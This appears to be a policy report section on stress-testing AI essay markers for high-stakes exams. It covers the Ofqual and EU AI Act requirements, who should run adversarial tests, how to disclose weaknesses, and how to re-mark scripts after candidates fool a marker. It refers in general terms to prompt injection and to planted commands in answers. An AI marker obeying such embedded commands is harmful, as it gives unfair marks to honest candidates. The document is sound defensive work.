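Ofqual (2024), England's exams regulator, says it told all awarding bodies in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. One reason is that marking requires human judgement. Ofqual also thought that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. It does not count software as AI if human experts set all the marking rules and the software can't go beyond them, so a fixed rule that looks for "oxygen" would not count.

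Williamson's January 2026 working paper keeps the bar in place. Williamson finds no general case for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, but leaves room for evidence about particular exams and welcomes AI as a check on human marking. In *Ofqual boss*, an article published the same month, Bauckham (2026), the head of the regulator, wrote that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". He also stressed that students must be able to challenge their marks, which is harder if nobody can explain them.

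Adversarial testing could usefully check compliance with Ofqual's existing rule that marking must take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. Williamson notes that a neural marker might ignore half a response without anyone knowing. Testers could replace the second half of an essay with irrelevant text and see whether the mark falls. SkipFlow would presumably have failed this test, since it ignored most of the essay in one example.

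The industry's *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* call for less than the full test described here. They recommend that developers measure how accurately their systems identify unusual responses, document how those systems handle attempts at gaming, and have a written plan for scoring errors. ITC/ATP updated the guidelines in July 2025 and describe them as advice, not mandatory practice.

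ETS's guide recommends testing a marking system on known atypical answers and evaluating the results separately from its general accuracy. But the examples in its case studies are blank, very short, off-topic or in the wrong language. A system could pass all of those checks without being tested on answers that contain a false example or a command.

The EU's AI Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, along with several uses of biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance. The biometric category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so a board must decide how much an attack may inflate marks. Lawmakers have been revising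 the timetable, so boards should check the current text of the law for start dates.

### Who should run the test

Morley and Walland recommend that an internal team look for weaknesses before candidates find them. This team can work quickly and see the full marking request, but it has reasons to test too gently when its employer has bought the system, and the supplier has an even stronger interest in a good result.

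The supplier could sensibly run routine checks, while the board's own team searches for new attacks and an independent laboratory carries out the final test with hidden material. The laboratory should choose the success criteria before it sees any results. The board also needs a contract that allows testing and publication. Without one, a supplier could refuse access, as Pearson did when Perelman asked to try its marker.

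Examiners and teachers should also take part. Security specialists may know a lot about prompt injection but not know which stock paragraphs coaching schools teach or which odd phrases an honest 16-year-old might write.

### Disclosing a weakness before it is fixed

Publishing an effective attack teaches it to candidates, but keeping it secret leaves universities and employers relying on marks that may be wrong, and other exam boards vulnerable if they use the same model. Software security researchers usually deal with a similar conflict by telling the supplier privately and publishing after an agreed period, often 90 days.

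The date of the next exam matters more than a standard disclosure period. If the exam is in three weeks and no fix is ready, the board should switch to human marking or have people read every script. It should immediately tell the supplier, the regulator and other boards that use the same marker. The public notice can give the type of attack, the exams at risk and how much the attack inflates marks, but leave out the exact wording. That would let universities judge how serious the problem is, though a determined attacker might work out the wording.

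The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* advise organisations that face a technical disruption, such as a server failure during a test, to be open with the public, avoid playing down the effects, and not speculate about remedies before investigating. Organisations may also bring in an independent party to investigate or review the findings. The reasons for this advice apply equally well when candidates have fooled an automated marker, although the guidelines don't extend it to that case.

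### Marks already awarded

If the board discovers an attack after marking, it first has to find the affected scripts. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every response if an AI marker gave an inappropriate mark and nobody could explain why. With a satisfactory explanation, the board might re-mark only the affected responses, but examiners would then apply slightly different criteria to those than the software had applied to the rest.

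Suppose a search of all 60,000 scripts finds 480 with a known trick. Examiners should re-mark those and a random sample of the others, in case the search missed some versions. If they check 600 of the others and find no inflated marks, the 95% upper bound on the share with inflated marks is about 0.5%, or roughly 300 of the remaining 59,520 scripts. This bound is more reliable than the one for 300 test attacks, because the sample is drawn at random from the scripts the board is worried about. The board can use it to decide whether to check more.

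Correcting a mark is separate from punishing the candidate. Some of the 480 candidates may have used the phrase innocently or learned it from a teacher without knowing its purpose. Examiners can give each essay the mark its content deserves, while a separate inquiry looks for evidence of intent.

Corrections are much easier before results come out. Afterwards, lowering an inflated mark could make someone lose a university place they have already taken up, but keeping the mark would be unfair to an honest candidate who missed the same place. If grade boundaries depended on the overall distribution of marks, the inflated scripts may also have pushed honest candidates down a grade. The board should recalculate those boundaries and raise any grades that were too low. Before the exam, it should publish its policy on lowering marks, so that it doesn't set the rules after it knows who would lose.

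Candidates will appeal, and the board will need to reconstruct how the system reached each mark. It should keep the original answer, the marking request, the model version and every output, including any warning from the guard. The board may be unable to rerun the marker if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so an examiner must be able to decide the appeal from the script alone.
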